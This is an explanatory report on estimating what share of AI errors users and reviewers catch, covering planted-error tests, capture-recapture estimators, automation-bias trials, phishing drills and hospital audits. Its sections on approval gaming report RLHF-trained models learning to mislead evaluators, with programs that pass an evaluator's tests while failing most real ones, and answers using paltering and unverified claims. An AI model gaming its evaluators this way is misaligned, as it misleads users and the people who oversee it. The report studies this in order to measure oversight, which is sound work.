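The coverage figures depend heavily on which errors the experimenter plants. Litvak discarded his first set because the errors were too basic and the models found them too easily. He made the later sets harder, partly by deleting text, so the 71% score can't be taken as the share of all errors in psychology papers that GPT-5.5 would find. He spread the errors evenly over his categories, though nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. He also spot-checked the planted errors rather than verifying all 100 by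 hand.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors and made 512 comments in total. The other 440 or so comments could point out faults that were already in the papers, or they could be nonsense. In general, the systems that caught more errors also made more comments. A reviewer who objected to every sentence could catch every planted error and still be useless.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got similar results with papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. Their best combination was GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program that checks a paper passage by passage against a running summary. It caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models caught 83.3% when their findings were pooled. Reviewer3 caught 26.5%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this partly to its practice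 of making only a few high-priority comments, which may be similar to what the BMJ's impatient reviewer did.

The close agreement between 71% and 71.6% is partly coincidence, since the two sets of errors are quite different. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model rewrite passages, and they didn't include a category for deleted information. The best combination caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign, so omissions aren't the only errors that are hard to catch, at least for AI reviewers. When the team checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, they judged 33 to be valid, five ambiguous and two not errors, so a reviewer would have been right to ignore those two. They also warn that errors written by one language model may be unusually noticeable to others. If so, coverage of the errors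 that matter to human experts would be lower. The same concern applies to Litvak's test, which he built with help from Anthropic's Claude.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran OpenAIReview on a public website, using an older Claude model, and collected users' votes on its comments. Users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments it showed them (2.5%), and 283 of the votes were negative. A language model sorted the negative votes by likely reason, attributing 109 to false alarms and 63 (22%) to users dismissing correct comments. The 22% is close to the share of dislikes that crowdworkers disagreed with in Meta's chatbot study.

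Users could vote only on comments the tool had made, and none of the reasons for a negative vote was that the tool had missed an error. Users could have mentioned a missed error in an optional text box, but only if they had found it themselves. Even the best configuration in the planted-error test missed more than a quarter of the planted errors.

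## Errors planted in software to estimate how many remain

Testers can also use the share of planted errors they find in a program to estimate how many genuine errors remain undiscovered. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this method in 1972. A similar estimate for chat traffic would give a developer the missing denominator in the coverage formula.

### Mills's estimate

Suppose an engineer plants 50 errors in a program and gives it to testers, who find 10 of them along with 40 genuine ones. They caught 10/50 = 20% of the planted errors. If they also caught 20% of the genuine ones, then

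genuine total = 40 / 0.20 = 200

and 160 genuine errors remain. In general, if testers find *s* of *S* planted errors and *g* genuine ones, the estimated total is *g* × *S*/*s*.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. Testers who find 10 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate of 11% to 33%, which puts the total between about 120 and 360. Planting more errors would narrow that range.

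Planting more errors doesn't correct the estimate if they are easier or harder to find than the genuine ones. In the university lecture notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, Cameron (2013) makes the estimate conditional on the planted faults being representative of actual faults. If testers find 20% of the planted errors but only 10% of the genuine ones, the 40 genuine errors they found come from a total of 400, so 360 remain rather than the estimated 160. The engineer can't detect this from the counts, which are 10 planted and 40 genuine errors in either case.

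The 40 errors found in Mills's example also have to be real. If 10 of them were false alarms, the estimate would drop from 200 to 150. Security researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities, and no developer found them all. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Someone therefore has to check every report before it goes into the formula, and for chat complaints that means reading the conversations.

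### Whether artificial faults resemble real ones

Much of the evidence on planting errors in software comes from mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and engineers check whether their tests detect them. They call the altered programs mutants. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) traces the case for mutants to two hypotheses from the 1970s: that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so their real errors are small, and that tests which catch simple errors will also catch more complex ones.

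Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether planted errors can substitute for real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites earlier work in which carefully selected mutants, which are copies of a program with small planted errors, gave a good indication of whether a set of tests would detect real faults. It also cites Patterson and colleagues, who studied how to decide which tests to run first and concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults.

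The kind of fault planted matters. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic or logic bugs and too few algorithmic ones. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) found that existing mutation tools could fully reproduce only 20% of the faults in the collections it examined, or 43% when excluding two collections that the tooling was never designed to handle.

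These comparisons are mostly about automated tests, whereas users catch approval gaming by reading. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested something closer to reading, by having 12 language models judge, without running anything, whether pieces of code for designing computer chips met their specifications. For 42 designs, the test included two faulty versions, one with a single automatically made change and one that was a language model's failed attempt at writing the design. The models made 504 judgements of each kind, and missed the fault in 9 judgements of the artificial bugs (1.8%) and 28 of the real ones (5.6%).

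The gap looks small as a difference in coverage, 98.2% against 94.4%, but it ruins Mills's estimate of what remains. The models caught 476 real bugs. Dividing by the detection rate for artificial bugs gives

476 / 0.982 = 485

so an engineer would conclude that about 9 real bugs had escaped, when 28 had. (These are misses added up over 12 models, so the same bug can count several times.)

Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, while a bug written by a language model sits inside code that the model generated to look right. If he is right, simple planted errors are poorly suited to measuring approval gaming, because training on approval would probably produce this kind of plausible-looking fault. However, his reviewers were machines, and human readers may be misled by different things.

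His experiment also shows how much a few wrong labels can distort the results. In six of his original 120 pairs, the version labeled buggy behaved the same as the correct one and failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Before he removed those six pairs, they accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses, all cases where the reviewers had been right.

Language models can also plant more varied faults than a tool that swaps symbols. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) found that the models could use the surrounding code to make changes that fixed rules don't cover. But they sometimes changed several things at once or replaced too much of the original, so a more elaborate fault isn't necessarily more realistic.

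### CriticGPT and its successor

People can also plant errors that are too hard to find. OpenAI did this on purpose in 2024 when it trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that criticizes code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors edited subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and explained each bug as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

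CriticGPT caught far more of these inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. The team also tested it on bugs that people had already noticed in ordinary ChatGPT answers. These were less severe and, unsurprisingly, easier to catch. We can't estimate from either set what share of ordinary bugs a reviewer would catch, because the inserted bugs were designed to be hard to find and the other set leaves out every bug that the original readers missed.

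Training on the inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. On naturally occurring bugs, one version could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because it made fewer, more reliable claims. Still, a developer who looked only at the inserted bugs would have overestimated the improvement.

In another experiment, the team ran CriticGPT on approved work: ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the criticism in front of them, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% of the answers were marked down as much. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because CriticGPT had picked out suspicious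 answers for the first group and its criticism may have swayed the contractors. But many of the approved answers clearly had faults that the first contractor hadn't noticed.

By December 2025, OpenAI had built a successor into its Codex coding models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside OpenAI. The company accepted slightly lower coverage in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

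In one test of coverage, Trębacz and colleagues counted how many problems the new reviewer found out of those that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The team acknowledges that this set includes only problems people had already noticed. OpenAI's test on user-flagged conversations has the same limitation.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, but like the votes on OpenAIReview's comments, these figures don't count the bugs it missed. The team also saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, though they don't give a number. This is better evidence, since a later fix can reveal a bug that the review missed.

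Other recent tests also use defects known from a project's history instead of planted ones. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the strongest of nine review agents detected about a third of the known defects. The best agent in another test, described below, caught 72%. The two tests used different agents and different defects, so neither figure can serve as a general coverage rate.

### Using two detectors instead of planting errors

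A developer can avoid planting errors by having two detectors search the same conversations separately and comparing what they find. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. Statisticians call the method capture-recapture, and software engineers have applied it to inspections since 1992.

Suppose that users complain about 60 bad conversations in a week of chat traffic. Auditors who haven't seen the complaints flag 80, and 12 conversations are on both lists. If there are *N* bad conversations in total, complaints catch a share of 60/*N*. If they catch the same share of the auditors' 80, the expected overlap is 80 × 60/*N*. Setting that equal to 12 gives

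*N* = 60 × 80 / 12 = 400

so complaints cover 60/400 = 15% of the bad conversations.

A shorter way to get the 15% is to divide 12 by 80. The auditors' finds serve the same purpose as Mills's planted errors, because they are a set of known bad conversations against which the developer can test the complaints. So false complaints don't affect the coverage figure unless the auditors make the same mistake, although they do inflate the estimated total. If 12 of the 60 complaints were false alarms, removing them would lower the total to 48 × 80 / 12 = 320, and coverage would still be 48/320 = 15%.

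With an overlap of only 12, coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%, and the total from about 250 to 680. To count the overlap, the developer also has to be able to match each complaint to its conversation. If auditors start from the complaints, the overlap will be too large and complaints will appear to catch more than they do.

### When both detectors miss the same things

Even if users and auditors never communicate, they may have trouble with the same conversations. Suppose there are really 1,000 bad conversations, including 600 with concealed errors that neither users nor auditors can recognise:

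| | Visible faults | Concealed errors | All bad conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Users complain | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Auditors flag | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Both | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The developer sees the same counts as before (60, 80 and 12) and so calculates the same total of 400 and coverage of 15%, but true coverage is 6%.

The same bias appears when the concealed errors are merely harder to find. Let *p* be the chance that a user flags a particular bad conversation and *q* the chance that an auditor does. The expected overlap is *N* times the average of *pq*, which is

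*N* × (average *p* × average *q* + covariance of *p* and *q*)

The capture-recapture formula leaves out the covariance between users' and auditors' chances of catching an error. If conversations that are hard for users are also hard for auditors, the covariance is positive, and the two groups catch more of the same errors than they would if it were zero. The estimated total is then too low, which makes coverage look too high. The opposite can happen if, for example, users mostly complain about rudeness and auditors mostly look for factual errors. For approval gaming, the first bias seems more likely because outputs that fool users can fool auditors too.

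A random audit can remove the bias. If auditors draw conversations at random and recognise every bad one they draw, all bad conversations have the same *q*. The covariance is then zero no matter how much *p* varies, and the 15% is a fair estimate. But if auditors miss the concealed errors in their sample, the estimate is biased again.

We can see how large the bias is when the total is known. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught 500 of them before the code was accepted, and the other 500 were found only afterwards. They gave the original code changes to AI review agents. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its top five comments on each change.

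So the agent found 398 of the first 500 and 321 of the second, or 719 altogether. Treating the human reviewers and the agent as two detectors, capture-recapture gives

500 × 719 / 398 = 903

instead of 1,000. Human coverage comes out at 55% instead of 50%, which is not a bad error. The estimate of what's left is much worse. Between them, the humans and the agent caught 821 bugs, so the formula implies that 82 remain, when in fact 179 do. And all 1,000 are bugs that somebody eventually found. Any that are still undiscovered would make the true shortfall larger.

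The overlap here isn't complete. Yang and colleagues found that humans were better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. Using different kinds of detector evidently helps, but it doesn't make the detectors independent.

### Estimators that allow for unequal difficulty

Statisticians have developed estimators for cases in which some errors are harder to find than others. One of the best known, published by Anne Chao in 1987, uses the number of errors that exactly one detector found (*f*₁) and the number that exactly two found (*f*₂). With *t* detectors, the number that nobody found is at least about

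((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Suppose five auditors read the same conversations. If 30 bad conversations are flagged by exactly one auditor and 15 by exactly two, the formula estimates that all five auditors missed another 0.8 × 900/30 = 24. If only 5 are flagged by exactly two, the estimate rises to 72. When most of the flagged conversations were flagged by only one auditor, the auditors have probably missed many others.

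Chao's formula gives a minimum, and it still assumes that the auditors work independently and are about equally good. With only two detectors, it barely changes the estimate. It gives a total of 408 instead of 400 for the chat example, and 933 instead of 903 for Yang's bugs, which is still short of 1,000. It also gives 408 in the invented example with 600 concealed errors. No formula can estimate the number of concealed errors from these data, because errors that no detector can find don't affect the counts.

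Studies of software inspections, in which several engineers read the same document and list its defects, mostly confirm that the estimated totals are too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the underestimation to assumptions that software development doesn't fully satisfy. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial. A developer who compares complaints with one audit has only two detectors, which is equivalent to having two inspectors.

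*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommended a different estimator, the jackknife, which also allows for some errors being harder to find than others. It adds that the field needed more experience applying these methods in practice.

A developer could also correct the estimate using past experience, for example by raising it if earlier estimates were typically 30% too low. Wohlin and colleagues improved their estimates with a correction that included an experience factor. However, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) identified theoretical limits to calibrating models on their errors in previous inspections, and confirmed those limits with data. The approach would be especially unreliable for a chatbot, since each new model may make different kinds of errors.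 A sensible developer would treat the 400 as closer to a minimum and the 15% as closer to a maximum, unless they had good reason to think that users and auditors notice different things.

### Planting errors without consent

In Cameron's description of fault seeding, an engineer plants errors without telling the testers. Inside a company this is usually harmless, because the testers are paid to look for errors and their employer knows where the planted ones are and can remove them. It may not be harmless when the people being tested don't work for the experimenter and never agreed to take part.

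In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted a few deliberately flawed contributions to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether its maintainers would notice the flaws. They used false names and didn't ask the project's permission. They said they had taken care that none of the flawed code would be merged, and the university's ethics board had decided that the work didn't count as research on human subjects.

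Many kernel developers were furious. In April 2021, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the university from contributing after further contributions from the same research group aroused suspicion. The student who had sent them denied that they were part of an experiment, but by then the maintainers had little reason to believe him. Volunteers reviewed more than 400 earlier contributions from people at the university and found that the large majority were sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

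There was a real argument for the experiment. Huge numbers of people depend on Linux, and an attacker wouldn't announce a malicious contribution in advance. In their apology, the researchers explained that they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. That concern is legitimate, because a warning can inflate the detection rate. In one experiment on code review, many developers who had overlooked a vulnerability found it after being warned that it existed.

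But the ethics board overlooked the fact that the experiment was testing people. The maintainers hadn't agreed to spend time on contributions that were never meant to help them, or to run the risk, however small, that a flaw would get through. The experiment also burdened people who had nothing to do with it, including other contributors at the university and the volunteers who rechecked their work.

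The researchers had better options than a specific warning or complete secrecy. They could have asked the project's leaders to approve the test and keep it from the other maintainers, or asked maintainers to agree to an unannounced test sometime in the following year. Under either option, reviewers would not have known which contribution to distrust. In Godlee's peer-review experiment, knowing about the test made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring about the second option.

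Getting consent would be harder for a chatbot company. A maintainer expects to receive flawed code and reviews it to catch the flaws, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax return expects help. If that person misses a planted error and the company is slow to point it out, the error may end up on the return.

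## Planted errors shown to the people who use a system

If researchers plant an error in a real user's tax return and the user misses it, the error can do harm. They can avoid this by showing AI output with known errors to volunteers in a study, where a missed error does no harm outside the experiment.

### Twelve teachers and an AI judge

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's score and reasoning for each quality, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could change their own score.

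The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed from the originals by at least two points. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but didn't say that they had altered any. They discarded eight of the planted scores as unsuitable, which left 26. Nine of these were too generous and 17 were too harsh.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, participants caught 44% of the planted errors. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the sound scores, which were false alarms. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off, where a five-point scale showed a 1 in place of a 5 or the reverse.

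Part of the 44% may be luck, because someone who objected to a tenth of all scores at random would catch a tenth of the errors. If participants truly recognised a share *k* of the errors and objected to 10% of the rest anyway, then

*k* + 0.10(1 − *k*) = 0.44

which makes *k* about 38%.

The errors were also relatively easy to check, because Dong and colleagues kept only those that a viewer could verify from the video without outside knowledge. One video, a lesson on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contained a mistake that does take outside knowledge to spot. The narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 participants accepted the explanation when they first scored the video, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. If an AI made an error like that one, these participants would probably miss it, so they would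 likely catch less than 44% of everything an AI might get wrong. On the other hand, the participants often disagreed with one another even before they saw the AI's scores, so some of the apparent misses may be differences of opinion about a subjective rating.

The AI also made six errors of its own, where a score the team hadn't altered was more than a point away from the reference score. The team left these out of the detection analysis. Comparing their catch rate with that of the planted errors would show whether planted errors were easier to catch. The ratings are public, so anyone could do this, although six errors would give only a rough answer.

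Participants rarely changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. The paper concludes that experts often recognise a problem without revising their ratings. But someone who has already scored a video and then rejects the AI's score has no reason to change their own. Explicit disagreement is therefore a more useful signal for developers to collect than edits. It separated bad scores from good ones fairly well (44% against 10%), while edits hardly separated them at all.

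### Doctors with wrong advice

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

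Graders who didn't know which doctors had received the errors gave the first group an average score of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second group 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

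The effect on the flawed cases alone was probably about twice as large. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did not lower accuracy on the other three, first-choice accuracy fell by about 37 points on the cases with wrong advice. A doctor who abandons the right diagnosis because of bad advice has missed the error, so at least about 37% of the planted errors would have gone uncaught.

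The true share could be much higher. A doctor can overlook an error and still reach the right diagnosis for other reasons, or never read the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial measured how much harm the errors did, but to measure coverage, the researchers would also have had to ask the doctors which recommendations they thought were wrong.

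More experienced readers catch more planted errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

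A chatbot that is usually right builds credibility in the same way, over far more than ten answers. The experiments also contained an unusually high share of errors. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the Pakistani trial's second group, and about a quarter of the scores in EduPanel's. Anyone who spots one error may start looking for more. People who use a chatbot that is seldom wrong get fewer reminders to check, so they may well catch a smaller share of its errors than the volunteers did.

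Doctors can do better if something directs their attention to the recommendations that may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that reflected the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. But if all three models rate a wrong diagnosis highly, the light turns green and doesn't warn the doctor.

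### What approval does to the errors that remain

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which errors people would see. Training on approval, by contrast, leaves the errors that evaluators don't notice, just as correcting the heart failure article would leave the discrepancies that are hardest to find. In a simple case, we can calculate how much harder the remaining errors are to notice.

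Let *d* be the chance that a person notices a particular error. Across all errors, *d* has an average *m* and a variance *v*. Suppose an evaluator looks at each error once, and only the errors that get past the evaluator survive. An error survives with probability 1 − *d*, so the average chance of noticing a surviving error is

average of *d*(1 − *d*) / average of (1 − *d*) = *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*)

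Suppose people notice half of the kinds of error 60% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Then *m* is 0.35 and *v* is 0.0625, and one round of filtering lowers the average chance of noticing a remaining error from 35% to 25%. After five rounds it is 11%, because almost all the remaining errors are of the kinds people notice 10% of the time.

The drop depends on *v*. If every error were equally noticeable, *v* would be zero, and filtering would reduce the number of errors without making the remaining ones harder to catch. But some errors are much more noticeable than others, as Cole's 260 readers showed with one clinical trial report. An experimenter who plants errors at random measures *m*, while users of a model trained on approval face the errors that got through the filter. Training can also do more than filter, since a model can learn to make new errors that are more persuasive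 than any it made before.

### The evidence from Wen and colleagues

The human study by Wen and colleagues comes closest to measuring this gap directly. They calculated how often people approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The questions were therefore the same, but the wrong answers and the model's arguments for them differed.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs noticed before RLHF | Noticed after RLHF | Ratio |
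|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general chat preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 1.8 |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of people's verdicts on such arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 1.7 |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 1.4 |

The ratio is the factor by which a developer would overstate coverage by testing people on the untrained model's errors. As with Mahmud's chip-design bugs, the estimate of how many errors remain would be off by a larger factor. If users with the detection rates in the top row caught 100 of the trained model's errors, they would have missed 236, but a developer who had calibrated on the untrained model would estimate that they had missed 88.

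The programming task shows how errors of this kind can arise. In a pilot, Wen's evaluators usually tried a program on two or three simple inputs, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, one program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but was easier to reject. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first.

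The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. When the team trained a model with correctness as the reward, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The cut-off passages are a serious problem for the two question-answering rows, because they made it impossible for the model to learn the right answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have pushed the model towards dense code for reasons unrelated to the evaluators.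 They reran only the setup in the top row. With a newer model, the gaming disappeared even when they used the cut-off passages again, although the model then learned very little. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

This dispute doesn't matter much for choosing planted errors. Whether by accident or by design, the reward had no access to the truth and favoured answers that sounded right, and people then missed more errors. The dispute matters a lot for estimating the size of the gap in ordinary products. A factor of 1.4 or 1.8 is not a sound estimate for a current chatbot, because a developer who gives its model the whole document and rewards correct answers may get a much smaller gap. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this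 has already happened in real products, through optimisation for feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models' outputs before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In the paper's Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims became more common, as did paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. These results fit Wen's account, but the paper didn't test whether readers notice the misleading statements, so it doesn't show what share of them people would catch.

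### Choosing which errors to plant

A developer can make planted errors more realistic by selecting them with the same pressure that training applies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a convenient tool, best-of-*N* selection. The model writes *N* answers to a prompt, and a reward model (the model that imitates people's ratings) picks the one it scores highest. A larger *N* means stronger selection. The developer could use it like this:

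1. Collect ordinary prompts for which there is some way to check the answer, such as a full set of tests or a source document.
2. Have the model write *N* answers to each prompt, and let the reward model pick its favourite.
3. Check the favourite, and keep it if it is wrong.
4. Pick another of the *N* answers at random, and keep that one if it is wrong.
5. Show both sets to people, mixed with correct answers so that false alarms can be counted too.

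With *N* = 16, the highest-reward answer is on average at about the 94th percentile of the model's answers. If people notice 50% of the errors in randomly picked answers but only 30% of those in the highest-reward answers, selecting for approval favours errors that people miss. Repeating the test with 4 and 64 answers would show whether the gap keeps growing as selection gets stronger. These results would be more useful than a single coverage figure because nobody knows exactly which *N* corresponds to a given amount of training.

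Picking the highest-scoring answer before checking whether it is wrong keeps the errors in roughly the proportions that users would encounter if the developer selected answers this way. Discarding the correct answers first and then picking the highest-scoring failure would be faster, but it would produce an error even for prompts that the model nearly always gets right. The drawback of picking first is that it yields few errors. If 10% of the highest-scoring answers are wrong, the developer needs 1,000 prompts to get 100 errors.

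The reward model also has to have the same weaknesses as real users. Strong selection can find answers that exploit a quirk of the reward model but look strange to any person. Wen and colleagues cite an older system that earned high automatic scores with barely readable summaries. People would notice errors in such answers more easily than errors in randomly picked ones, and the developer would wrongly conclude that selection does no harm. A small trial can rule this out by confirming that people prefer the reward model's favourites to the random picks.

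Contractors had to insert bugs for CriticGPT that were hard for an AI critic to find, but such bugs don't necessarily please people.

Some kinds of approval gaming have no obvious ground-truth test. No dataset lists the correct amount of praise for a business plan, for example, whereas a program can be tested by running it. Experts with plenty of time would have to judge answers for flattery and unwarranted confidence instead. For omitted caveats, they could list what an answer must mention before seeing any of the model's attempts. A missing warning would then be as easy to score as a wrong number.

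### What people say about checking

Asking people whether they check AI output would be much cheaper than planting errors. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey that asked 1,503 people in the United States about this. The researchers work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, part of an American non-profit that produces public-service advertising. They ran the survey in May 2025, so it describes habits from well over a year ago.

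People answered an open question about whether, why and how they check results from generative AI. In 669 of the 890 usable answers (75%), they described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always". Another 24% said they rarely or never did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as a web search.

This looks much better than the 44% that EduPanel's participants caught, but the two figures measure different things. The 75% is a share of people, and it includes anyone who checks one answer in twenty. The 44% is a share of errors, among people who were looking at each score because the experiment required it. Suppose that 75% of users check, that they check a fifth of their answers, and that they catch 44% of the errors in those. They would notice

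0.75 × 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.066

or 6.6% of all errors. The fifth is a guess, and the survey can't improve on it because "sometimes" could mean almost any frequency.

People's reasons for checking are more informative than the headline figure. In 11% of the answers, people said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. They have therefore partly noticed the error before they check. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when the output contains only errors that are difficult to spot, and those are the errors that selecting for approval favors. Others said they used to check but stopped as they came to trust the AI, the effect Dratsch's ten correct suggestions were meant to produce.

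Respondents also liked being told that they could flag bad results and that their feedback would improve the product. This is weak evidence that they would flag bad results, since Google's developers rated only 0.6% of their coding assistant's turns. A researcher could test the value of such answers by asking people how often they check results, giving them planted errors a few weeks later, and seeing whether those who claim to check more catch more.

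### Phishing drills

Volunteers in a study know that someone is watching, so to find out what people catch during ordinary work, an experimenter has to plant errors in that work. Employers have done something similar for years with phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to get people to click a link or give away a password. Many companies send their staff harmless imitations. The company knows how many it sent, so it can calculate what share the staff reported.

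Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent fake phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. They added a button for reporting suspicious messages to the email program, and counted reports as well as clicks. Both counts are necessary because an employee who deletes a fake email without reporting it is safe but tells the security team nothing.

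Employees kept sending reports throughout the study, and together these reports quickly alerted the company to new phishing campaigns. This is type discovery, and phishing is well suited to it because the same email goes to many people, so one early report can protect the rest. A chatbot's errors vary more, and two users may receive the same kind of false claim in such different words that nobody connects their complaints.

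Later research shows how much the result depends on the phishing email used. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Fewer than 2% clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but about 30% clicked on a link about a supposed change to the vacation policy. Training made a difference of less than two percentage points. If the organisation had sent only the Outlook email, it would have concluded that its staff rarely fall for phishing. A chatbot developer who planted only crude errors would similarly overestimate how well users catch errors.

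A live test of a chatbot would also have to be large, because so few users report anything. If users report 1.5% of errors, planting 100 would produce one or two reports, too few for the developer to learn much. Planting 2,000 would produce about 30, enough to put coverage between roughly 1% and 2%, but the developer would have to give real users 2,000 wrong answers.

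## Hospital incident reports checked against expert review of patient records

Researchers can also measure coverage without giving anyone a wrong answer, by searching for past errors and checking how many of them people reported. Hospitals are a good place to do this because they ask staff to file an incident report when a patient comes to harm, and they keep detailed records that outside experts can read later.

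### A national audit

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, covers patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. The auditors randomly selected 785 of the about one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, then excluded five whose hospitals were under investigation.

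The auditors reviewed these patients' records in two stages, so that physicians didn't have to read all of them. A case went on to the second stage if at least one of these was true:

- Billing data listed a diagnosis that the patient didn't have on arrival.
- A nurse who read the record found signs of possible harm.
- The patient was back in hospital within 30 days.

Physicians then read the records of the 420 selected cases and identified 302 harms. They classed 128 as serious, for example because the harm prolonged the hospital stay or led to death. The other 174 were temporary but needed treatment.

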